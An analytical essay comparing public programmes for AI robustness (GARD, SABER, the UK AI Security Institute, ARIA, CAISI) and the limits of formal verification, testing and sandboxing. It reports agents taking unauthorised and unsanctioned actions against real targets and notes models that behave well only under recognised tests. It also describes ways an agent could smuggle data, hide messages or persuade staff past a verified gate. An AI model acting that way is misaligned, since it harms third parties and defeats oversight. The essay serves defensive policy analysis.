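Machine-learning software learns to recognise objects from examples, and it can make mistakes that no person would make. DARPA (2019) describes a stop sign that researchers had altered. A driver would still have recognised it, but a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for this work, has described a military equivalent in which the software mistakes a tank for a school bus. A programmer can't fix such a mistake by correcting a line of code, because the fault lies in what the software learned.

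DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find better defences against attacks that deceive AI systems. Researchers had already proposed dozens of defences, but each typically worked only against the attack it was designed for. DARPA's *GARD* lists three goals: a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests that resemble real situations. Intel led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and gave the value of their four-year project only as "multimillion-dollar".

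The programme's clearest product was a way to test defences. In December 2021 DARPA released Armory, a virtual testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can vary (DARPA 2021). Contractors also supplied a library of attacks and defences, and a set of images for studying attacks on physical objects. Google contributed "test dummies", which are defences its researchers know to be broken, so that other people can practise working out why they fail. DARPA explained that designers often expected a defence to work against a whole range of attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it.

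GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said he was copying cryptographers, who publish their methods and invite everyone to try to break them. Tests that anyone can run also avoid one of the Orange Book's problems, the months of waiting for an evaluator to rule on what a phrase means. But a designer can tune a defence to the attacks in the library, and real attackers can use attacks that aren't in it.

By March 2024, GARD was winding down and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That means they were better than other defences, which the Pentagon's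 budget documents described as "brittle". He didn't say how often attacks still succeeded, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the HACMS red team's results.

### SABER's red team

A year later DARPA was preparing a programme on the same problem, because it still didn't know how much danger its AI systems were in. Nearly all the published attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that such results may be weak evidence of what would happen in a real military operation. An attack that fools one camera in good light might fail against a moving vehicle with several kinds of sensor.

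Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to have a red team attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* limits the targets to ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the communications or the data used to train the model.

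*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) divides the participants into three groups. Contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit, a government team that includes military operators uses the toolkit, and "blue teams" bring vehicles they have already developed. The programme lasts 24 months, with four for preparation, nine for attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine for attacks on a drone and two for writing up the results. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the vehicle, from complete knowledge to very little. HACMS gave its red team complete knowledge, so it couldn't measure how much an attacker's ignorance protects a vehicle, but SABER could.

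Bastian measures success by the effectiveness of the red team. Write *P* for the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, and *T* and *C* for the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Effectiveness is then

*R* = 1 ÷ (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres per second to 5, so *P* is 0.5. Let *T* and *C* both be 0.8, and let performance count for half the score and time and cost for a quarter each. The sum in brackets is then 0.65, and *R* is about 1.54. Bastian's target is a 40% rise in *R* between the first experiment and the last, which here means about 2.15. The red team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to about 1.3 metres per second, or by preparing the same attack with 46% less time and money.

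An army should worry about both, because more enemies can afford a cheap attack. But the score alone doesn't show how easily an enemy can stop the vehicle, and it doesn't reward work that makes the vehicle harder to stop.

DARPA deliberately left defence out of SABER. When a prospective bidder asked whether the programme wanted defences as well as attacks, DARPA answered in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but making their vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope. HACMS also paid for building, so its contractors had money to act on the red team's findings in each round. SABER's blue teams will need funding from elsewhere to do the same.

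There are good reasons for SABER to start with attacks alone. If a laboratory attack doesn't work outdoors, a defence against it is wasted money, and GARD had already paid for defences without settling which attacks mattered. The HACMS builders could start from formally verified software, seL4 and CompCert, but SABER has no verified vision system to put into a vehicle. A permanent red team would also still be useful after today's drones are obsolete. DARPA hopes to pass the work on to the Pentagon's testing office and US Cyber Command, among others.

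After the Air Force's tiger teams had broken into every system they tried, the Anderson Panel proposed building more secure ones. If SABER's red team is equally successful, someone will have to pay to build AI systems that better withstand attack.

SABER will probably do little for chatbots, because DARPA excluded large language models, the kind of AI behind them. Participants in the exercises also need a Secret clearance, and researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish. Bastian told SIGNAL that companies were already testing language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning that the military puts in vehicles. This fits the precedent, in which the state pays for security that companies overlook. But here the state is a customer paying to protect its own equipment, as the NSA was when it commissioned LOCK, rather than to protect the public from commercial products.

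DARPA warned bidders to expect a "limited budget". It planned to start in early November 2025, and the attacks would last through November 2026 for the ground vehicle and until August 2027 for the drone. In February 2026 it announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) says more awards may follow.

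### How long commercial safeguards last

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, attacks the safeguards of leading commercial AI models and works with the developers to improve them. This is some of what the HACMS red team did for aircraft. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, which also covers tests of what models can do in fields like biology and hacking. Companies cooperate voluntarily and pay for their own safeguards.

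The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering two years of research on more than 30 systems. Its testers reported finding vulnerabilities in every system they tested. They looked in particular for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and found one for every system.

Computer Weekly reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. However, the improvement applied only to some models and some kinds of request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that protection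 still varies between companies.

Safeguards that take an expert several hours to break will stop a casual user, but an intelligence service or a well-organised gang can easily spare that time. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also share it, so the next attacker may need no expertise. However, the institute's testers are unusually skilled, and outside criminals might need much longer. The time needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't reflect a company's ability to change its safeguards after an attack or close the attacker's account. Still, safeguards that fail within a day fall far short of the standard set by an aircraft that withstood six weeks of attack by people who had its source code.

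Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced in *Updates on AISI's work* an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the computing time they can buy matters more than the number of experts they can hire.

A later test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the same thing in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did break the safeguards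 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This complicates the precedent's first premise, that buyers left to themselves pay for little more than product-grade security. All four companies sell to similar customers, yet two had built much stronger safeguards than the others without a government paying for the extra protection. Perhaps they feared regulation or a scandal, or their managers took the danger more seriously. Still, a state can easily afford $14,000, so even the two best results don't show that a company has reached adversarial grade.

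It's hard to say whether the institute's testing helped. It described its collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, and those two companies made the models that withstood the attacks. But companies that volunteer for outside attacks may already have cared more about their safeguards. The institute also had a partnership with Google DeepMind, which it expanded in December 2025, and a Google model was one of the two that failed. A fairer test would compare each company's safeguards before and after the institute's advice.

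### Models that anyone can download, and agents that leave the test

A strong safeguard on one company's model may only delay an attacker, who could wait about half a year and download a model that is about as capable. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. In 2026 the institute found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

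That weakens the case for spending public money on filters that only one company can run, and strengthens the case for research on safeguards that stay with the weights. One such safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective for models of proteins, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further.

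The institute has also begun testing whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do things they aren't authorised to do. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. The institute's red team tests the monitors that AI companies use to watch the agents they use internally.

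In the same year, the institute had trouble with its own safeguards when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. The institute disclosed the incident, traced the conduct to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and changed its test security, but said in October 2026 that work remained.

The incident is a reason to doubt that the lessons of HACMS will carry over easily to AI. A sandbox is the AI safeguard most like the partitions that seL4 protects, and the government's own specialists had a strong reason to get theirs right. The incident doesn't prove that better isolation was available and the institute failed to buy it. An agent can also cause harm through a connection that the testers opened deliberately, and no kernel would have prevented that. The institute was already studying the danger, having published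 a test in March of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

### Grants for research

The institute also funds outside researchers. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 each for "systemic" AI safety, which concerns protecting the institutions and services that AI affects. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, so that round cost at most £4 million.

The Alignment Project is larger and comes closer to paying for better safeguards. It supports research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of it went to those projects, each would receive an average of £450,000. Some of the money comes from private backers, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

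Public funding may still be justified even though companies are willing to contribute. Open research, such as seL4's proofs, also benefits a company's rivals, but each contributor to a joint fund pays for only a small part of the research and gets all the results.

But these are research grants, and a researcher can fulfil one by publishing a paper. The HACMS contractors had to hand over working vehicles for experts to attack, whereas nobody has to put an Alignment Project result into a product or defend it against a red team. These looser requirements may be appropriate while researchers are still looking for methods. The Australian government supported the seL4 team for years before there was a proved kernel that could be installed in a helicopter.

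### ARIA's change of plan

Of these programmes, Safeguarded AI came closest to paying for a new kind of AI safeguard. ARIA, which the British government set up to finance ambitious research, allotted it £59 million. Under the original plan, one group would develop a language for describing part of the world and what an AI system must not do there, along with software to check proofs about it. A second would train AI systems to produce solutions together with those proofs. A third would try the method on practical problems, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

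For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would describe how power flows through it and specify that no line may carry more than a certain load. A powerful AI would then propose a schedule for the power stations, with a proof that the schedule respects the limit in the engineers' description. The gatekeeper would check the proof and reject any schedule without a valid one. Engineers could then use the schedule without trusting the AI, as long as they trusted their own description of the grid.

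If this had worked, ARIA could have shown governments and companies a finished example, as DARPA did with its helicopter. Instead, in May 2026 it redirected the programme towards AI-written verified software, partly because international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. That is a problem of demand, since ARIA could have paid to develop a gatekeeper but couldn't make AI companies connect their models to one.

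The Orange Book's top classes had a similar problem, but ARIA noticed it sooner. The new plan also has more obvious users, because companies and governments already need software that hackers can't break into.

Even if the change was sensible, it may have left a gap. Verified software could make a better sandbox for an AI agent or protect the computers that hold a model's weights, but it won't decide whether a chatbot should answer a question about viruses. With GARD finished and SABER limited to attacks on vehicles, the Alignment Project's grants are the main public funding in these programmes that could still lead to better safeguards for that decision.

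### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests AI models for dangers to national security, develops voluntary standards and serves as the industry's main contact in the government. It can't make a company submit a model or fix a flaw.

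The centre and its British counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

CAISI has also compared safeguards, reporting in September 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models tested. This is useful to a company choosing a supplier, since buyers usually can't see such differences for themselves. But a model that resists a common jailbreak could still fail against an expert who invents a new one, as all the models in the British tests did.

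Congress allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to spend up to $10 million on the centre in fiscal 2024. That is enough for a team of testers, but DARPA budgeted about $72 million for the first four years of HACMS, or about $18 million a year.

### How the budgets compare

The table includes one commercial figure for comparison. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its fiscal year to June 2025.

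| Programme or company | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | $10 million | Request for its last year, fiscal 2024 |
| SABER | $3.9 million | One contract, announced in February 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year, for all its work |
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | 20 awards, announced in April 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Total by February 2026, partly private |
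| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | The whole programme |
| US testing centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion | AI data centres, year to June 2025 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the seven public amounts add up to about $227 million, or 0.3% of Microsoft's figure. This total is crude because it mixes single years with whole programmes, leaves out most of what DARPA spent on GARD and probably counts some of the British institute's money twice. But correcting it could hardly change the conclusion that one company spends far more on data centres than these programmes spend on robustness. Setting aside 1% of Microsoft's budget for that year would have provided $800 million, more than three times the public total, so if companies don't pay for stronger safeguards, a lack of money in the industry isn't the reason.

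The comparison doesn't show how much companies spend on safeguards, because the money for a data centre goes mostly to buildings, chips and electricity. A fair comparison would need each company's budget for red teams, filters and safety research, which companies rarely publish. The choice of public programmes also affects the result. DefenseScoop reports that the White House requested another $310 million in fiscal 2025 for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy technology". If all of that counted as robustness spending, the public total would more than double.

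The gap does not show that the public programmes are too small, because similar sums have paid for high assurance before. The seL4 team's 25 person-years cost roughly $6 million at the rate Klein used, and Safeguarded AI's £59 million (about $77 million) is close to what DARPA budgeted for the first four years of HACMS. In seL4 and HACMS, though, engineers could write down what the system had to do and had some idea of how to prove it.

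## What can be specified, proved and contained in an AI system

Nobody has precisely specified what a chatbot must do to avoid giving dangerous help, and nobody knows how to prove that a model with billions of weights meets such a specification. But AI systems run on ordinary computers with ordinary network connections, and engineers can specify and prove limits on what those can do. The technical lessons of seL4 and HACMS therefore apply fairly well to a sandbox but hardly at all to a model's trained refusals.

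### The same question from two people

A worried parent and a would-be poisoner can ask a chatbot exactly the same question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer that protects the parent's child also helps the poisoner, and a rule based only on the question and the answer must treat both cases the same way.

A kernel's specification avoids this difficulty. For example, whether seL4 has correctly picked the next program to run doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on what happens afterwards.

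*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for mathematical guarantees about AI but admits that harmful advice is hard to define formally. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the definition would need a very detailed mathematical description of the world. Developers could instead forbid any advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a proof can't settle those disagreements.

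A company could specify something easier to measure, such as a rule that the chatbot never print any of 5,000 listed phrases. A short filter program could enforce that rule, and engineers could prove the program correct. An attacker would then ask for the answer in another language, or spread the task over ten innocent-looking questions. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. LOCK's builders had a milder version of the problem, since their proofs covered secrecy rules and most of the mail guard's flaws lay elsewhere. Smith compares formal assurance to a drug-sniffing dog, which finds what it has learned to look for.

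Another approach is to learn the definition of a harmful answer from examples. People label thousands of answers as harmful or harmless, a second model learns to imitate their labels, and the specification forbids any answer that the second model labels harmful. A proof that the system meets this specification would have some value, but it wouldn't show that the second model's labels are correct, and an attacker would look for harmful answers that it labels harmless.

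Specifying the whole system instead of the part that learned from examples can help. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian, but engineers can require a self-driving car to keep a certain distance from every object. This approach doesn't help much with a chatbot, because its output is text and the harm comes from what a reader does with it. It helps more with an agent that acts through a computer, because a rule like "never connects to a machine outside this list" is precise enough to prove, whereas "never does anything harmful online" is too vague.

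### Why a trained model is hard to prove things about

The seL4 team wrote its kernel with the proof in mind. The programmers knew what each of its roughly 10,000 lines was for and could use that knowledge to find the invariants for the proof. Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve its outputs, so anyone trying to prove properties of the model has no designer's reasoning to start from.

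The HACMS managers' advice against verifying old code applies even more strongly to a trained model, because no programmer ever knew what each part was supposed to do. Developers also keep retraining their models. The seL4 team could usually keep most of its proof when it changed a few lines of code, but retraining can change every weight at once.

Researchers can still prove some things about small networks. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. For example, a network with two such neurons might take a number *x* between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs the larger of *x* and zero, and the second outputs the larger of −*x* and zero. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

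The simplest method works out the range of each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so this method shows only that the sum is at most 2, and the proof fails. The verifier can then split the problem in two. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property for infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

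Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. A network with 300 neurons that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good tools eliminate huge numbers of cases at once, but they often run out of time.

### What the verifiers attempt

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the round of the field's annual competition that ended in July 2025. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. For each problem, a tool received a network, a property and a time limit, and had to prove the property or find an input that violated it. The table shows five of the 25 sets of problems.

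| Network | Weights | What the tool had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable from a given range of starting states |
| Sentence filters | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right label |
| Advisers that tell aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
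| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels, from one to all of them, doesn't change the label |

The teams faced these problems, but no tool necessarily solved them all. Fewer than half of the entrants voted to include the vision transformers or VGGNet16 in the main contest, so both went into a secondary one.

Transformers are the type of network behind chatbots. Full-sized ones are so hard to verify that the organisers' colleagues who proposed these two networks cut them to two and three layers. The small versions labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many as the larger of the two.

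The properties that have been proved are also narrow. A proof about one photograph covers that photograph and tiny changes to it, but not other photographs or a stop sign that someone has visibly marked. The collision advisers come closer to what a safety engineer wants, because their rules cover whole ranges of flight situations. But people can write sensible rules for them because they have only five inputs, such as the position and speed of the other aircraft.

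The sentence filters are the nearest thing in the competition to an AI safeguard. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is a machine, and the other is meant to recognise requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword the sentence in many ways, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use the tool to try to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the right label. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that such a filter could screen the inputs to a larger system.

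A proof of this kind covers only the filter, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. An attacker's wording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The researchers chose the rewordings, and a real attacker will look for one they didn't think of. The proof about the small filter is sound, but it is rather weak evidence about the safeguard as a whole.

The tools can also be wrong. The organisers gave ten points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They also included a set of false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find, so a tool that reported a proof of one of them probably had a bug.

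### What three million clean tests prove

Without a proof, a developer has to rely on tests. Suppose a company sends its chatbot *n* dangerous requests and the chatbot refuses them all. Write *p* for the chance that it complies with any one request. If the requests are independent, the chance that it refuses every one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, we look for the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

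(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chatbot complies less than once in a million requests. If one test fails, the company needs about 4.7 million tests in total. In practice the developers would probably retrain the model to fix the failure, and would then have to test the new model from the beginning.

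Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is about the right level of confidence, because a car with a true rate of exactly one in a million would still have a 37% chance of passing that test. The 95% upper bound after the test is three failures per million miles. Aviation engineers' rule of thumb, an hour of testing for each hour claimed between failures, is similarly lenient.

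A computer can easily send three million requests, but somebody has to decide whether each answer was dangerous. If another AI model judges the answers, "no failures" means only that that model detected none, so the problem of defining harm remains. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, because a service that receives 100 million dangerous requests a year would still comply with 100 of them.

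The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. A tester who tries 3 million random codes on a lock with a seven-digit code has a 74% chance of never opening it. If the lock stays shut, he can correctly claim that a random code opens it less than once in a million tries. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a burglar who notices can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 70 tries. The tester's bound doesn't apply to the burglar, because the burglar bases each try on what he learned from the last.

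People who attack chatbots do the same. They see how the model refused, change the request and try again. They can reuse any wording that works, so a failure that ordinary users might meet once in a million requests happens to the attacker on every request. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had arranged months of detailed testing.

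Adding a second safeguard may help less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if their mistakes are independent. Filters that learned from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, and an attacker will look for requests that both miss.

The AI system can break the assumption too. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss models that might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Three million clean answers would then show only how the model behaves during a test it recognises. A red team handles some of this better than random tests, because its members adapt as real attackers would. But if a red team fails to break a safeguard in six weeks, the rule of three gives no bound on the chance that a different team would break it the following week.

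### An agent behind a verified gate

A sandbox has to work even if the AI inside it behaves as badly as possible, so its designers don't need to prove anything about the model. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. The agent reads the code, runs tests, downloads public software packages and sends back corrected code. The company treats the agent like the Linux partition in the HACMS tests, where attackers could run anything they liked.

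One design places a small separate computer, the gate, between the agent's server and the network. The gate runs a fully verified version of seL4 and a short program that checks every outgoing message. A separate machine is useful because seL4's full set of proofs doesn't cover ordinary servers. The agent's server can remain unverified as long as its only network connection is to the gate.

Write *L* for the list of approved addresses and *B* for the most data the agent may send in an hour. The specification has two parts:

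1. Every message that leaves the gate goes to an address in *L*.
2. The messages that leave in any one hour add up to no more than *B*.

Engineers could prove that the gate's code obeys both rules for every possible message. This would be much less work than proving a kernel correct, and AI may soon be able to write most of the proof. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so the company can install a new model without redoing the proof.

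With *B* set at 10 megabytes an hour, the gate would deal with some possible harms much better than others.

| What the agent tries to do | Does the gate stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a computer that isn't on the list | Yes | The gate drops the message |
| Add an address to the list | Yes | The agent can't write to the gate's memory |
| Send a one-terabyte copy of a model to an approved address | In practice | It would take more than 11 years |
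| Send a stolen password to an approved address | No | The message is tiny and the address is allowed |
| Attack an approved site, or use it to reach others | No | The gate checks only where the message goes first |
| Hide a flaw in the code it delivers | No | Delivering code is its job |
| Persuade an employee to open another connection | No | It may write to employees |
| Give an employee dangerous instructions | No | To the gate, they are ordinary text |

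The failures in the lower half of the table can occur even when the proof is correct, because the agent needs those channels to do its work and the gate can't assess what passes through them. The military mail guard had the same limitation.

The company can narrow the channels by keeping its own copy of the public packages, so that the agent never contacts an outside site, and by having a programmer review every change to the code. Each measure makes the agent slower or less useful, and a tired reviewer can miss a well-hidden flaw.

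Ammann suggests a stricter remedy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). If the AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can convey at most one bit of information, by either answering or declining, so it can't hide a message in the answer. But most useful work has many acceptable answers. An agent that can choose freely between two names for each of 20 variables in a program can hide any of 2²⁰ messages, about a million, in code that works perfectly. Ammann therefore proposes limiting the amount of choice instead of requiring a single answer. Readers of her essay pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry a message.

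The gate's hardware is another weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one method, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program needs enough access to the memory, but not physical access. Putting the gate on its own computer keeps the agent away from the gate's memory, which is another reason to pay for the extra machine.

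### When agents leave the test

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems outside the test, as in the British institute's cyber evaluation. A verified gate would help if an agent had broken through the software meant to isolate it, but not if the testers had opened an internet connection by mistake, or had opened one deliberately and misjudged what the agent would do with it. In those two cases the gate would let the agent through, because the connection was on the list of what the testers had allowed.

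Fisher and colleagues are careful to limit their claims for formal methods to mistakes in writing the software, and they name configuration and untrustworthy users among the many other things a designer has to get right. A gate does at least require the testers to list the connections they intend to allow, and a colleague can compare that list with the test plan. The benefit is modest, but the comparison might catch an error that nobody would notice in a large and complicated set of network settings.

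Cyber evaluations are an awkward case because the agent's task is to break into computers. If the targets are imitations on a closed network, the list can be short and the gate strict. If the agent needs the public internet to look up techniques or download tools, the testers have to leave open the kind of channel the gate can't screen. They could reduce the risk by giving the agent stored copies of the web pages it is likely to need, but this would make the test less realistic.

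### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a much more ambitious version of the gate. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and David Dalrymple, who led ARIA's original gatekeeper programme. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI, or each of its outputs, and produces either a proof of compliance or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

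The gate in the example needs almost no world model, because its rules concern only addresses and message sizes. A robot needs a world model that includes its brakes, and an AI that recommends medical treatment needs one that includes the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models run from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every situation. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Informal tests are at level 1, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't yet checked. The rules for the gate would be level 3 specifications, which cover limited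 properties that people can write by hand.

A guarantee is only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. An AI that controls a power station might take 1,000 steps in a few minutes, so either the model has to be extremely accurate or the guarantee can cover only a short period.

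Ammann, also one of the 17, replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. Suppose a robot needs at most 4 metres to stop, even with the weakest brakes its designers think it could have. A rule that makes it start braking 4 metres from an obstacle is then safe, although nobody knows exactly how good the brakes are. The drawback is that a robot with better brakes will stop sooner than it needs to.

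She would add a monitor and a simple backup, as in Fisher's simplex architecture. The monitor would check that the world still matches the model. The verifier would then only have to show that the backup could still return the system to a safe state after the next couple of steps, not that the AI will be safe forever. Short guarantees are therefore more useful than they sound, provided a safe state exists. A robot can reach one by stopping, but a chatbot has none to return to once someone has read a dangerous recipe it produced.

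### The critics and the replies

Ammann answers two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to descriptions of the world, which are always simplified, and not to the world itself. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the software was free of certain faults, not that the lander would land. Dickson therefore doesn't expect guarantees that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform.

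Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that Dickson had overstated the approach's claim, which doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, and it answers the charge that its authors promise certainty, but not the objection about world models. If nobody can describe the situation, a small probability of harm is as hard to calculate as a zero probability.

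The two sides disagree most concretely about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that they can't make certain pathogens. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting which sequences are harmful would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of our own genetic material does. Ammann replies that scientists could show a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Such a rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

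Her rule is simpler than a simulation of the body, but it still requires someone to model how every viral protein interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, which she concedes is beyond current abilities. The rule would also miss toxins, which can do harm without any virus. Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, makes a more practical suggestion in his reply to the talk. A board of biologists would approve a list of safe sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This works like the gate, but with sequences in place of addresses. The board has the difficult job of deciding what is safe, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for its approval.

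Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. He agrees that it is getting better at writing proofs, but says the harder work is describing the world and deciding what to require. Ammann expects AI to help with that too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases its human authors missed. She wants people to check every part of the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model could introduce mistakes or deceive its users. Such checking seems wise, but it means human experts still limit how quickly the work can go.

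There is less disagreement about chatbots than the titles suggest. Ammann says natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and that Guaranteed Safe AI isn't a promising way to build a safe chatbot. She also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason about the weights of a large model. She proposes proving properties of the AI's outputs in fields such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is good and individual human choices matter less.

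A critic who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted complained that supporters restrict the approach to closed, well-understood fields when they argue that it is feasible, but talk about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects to test it.

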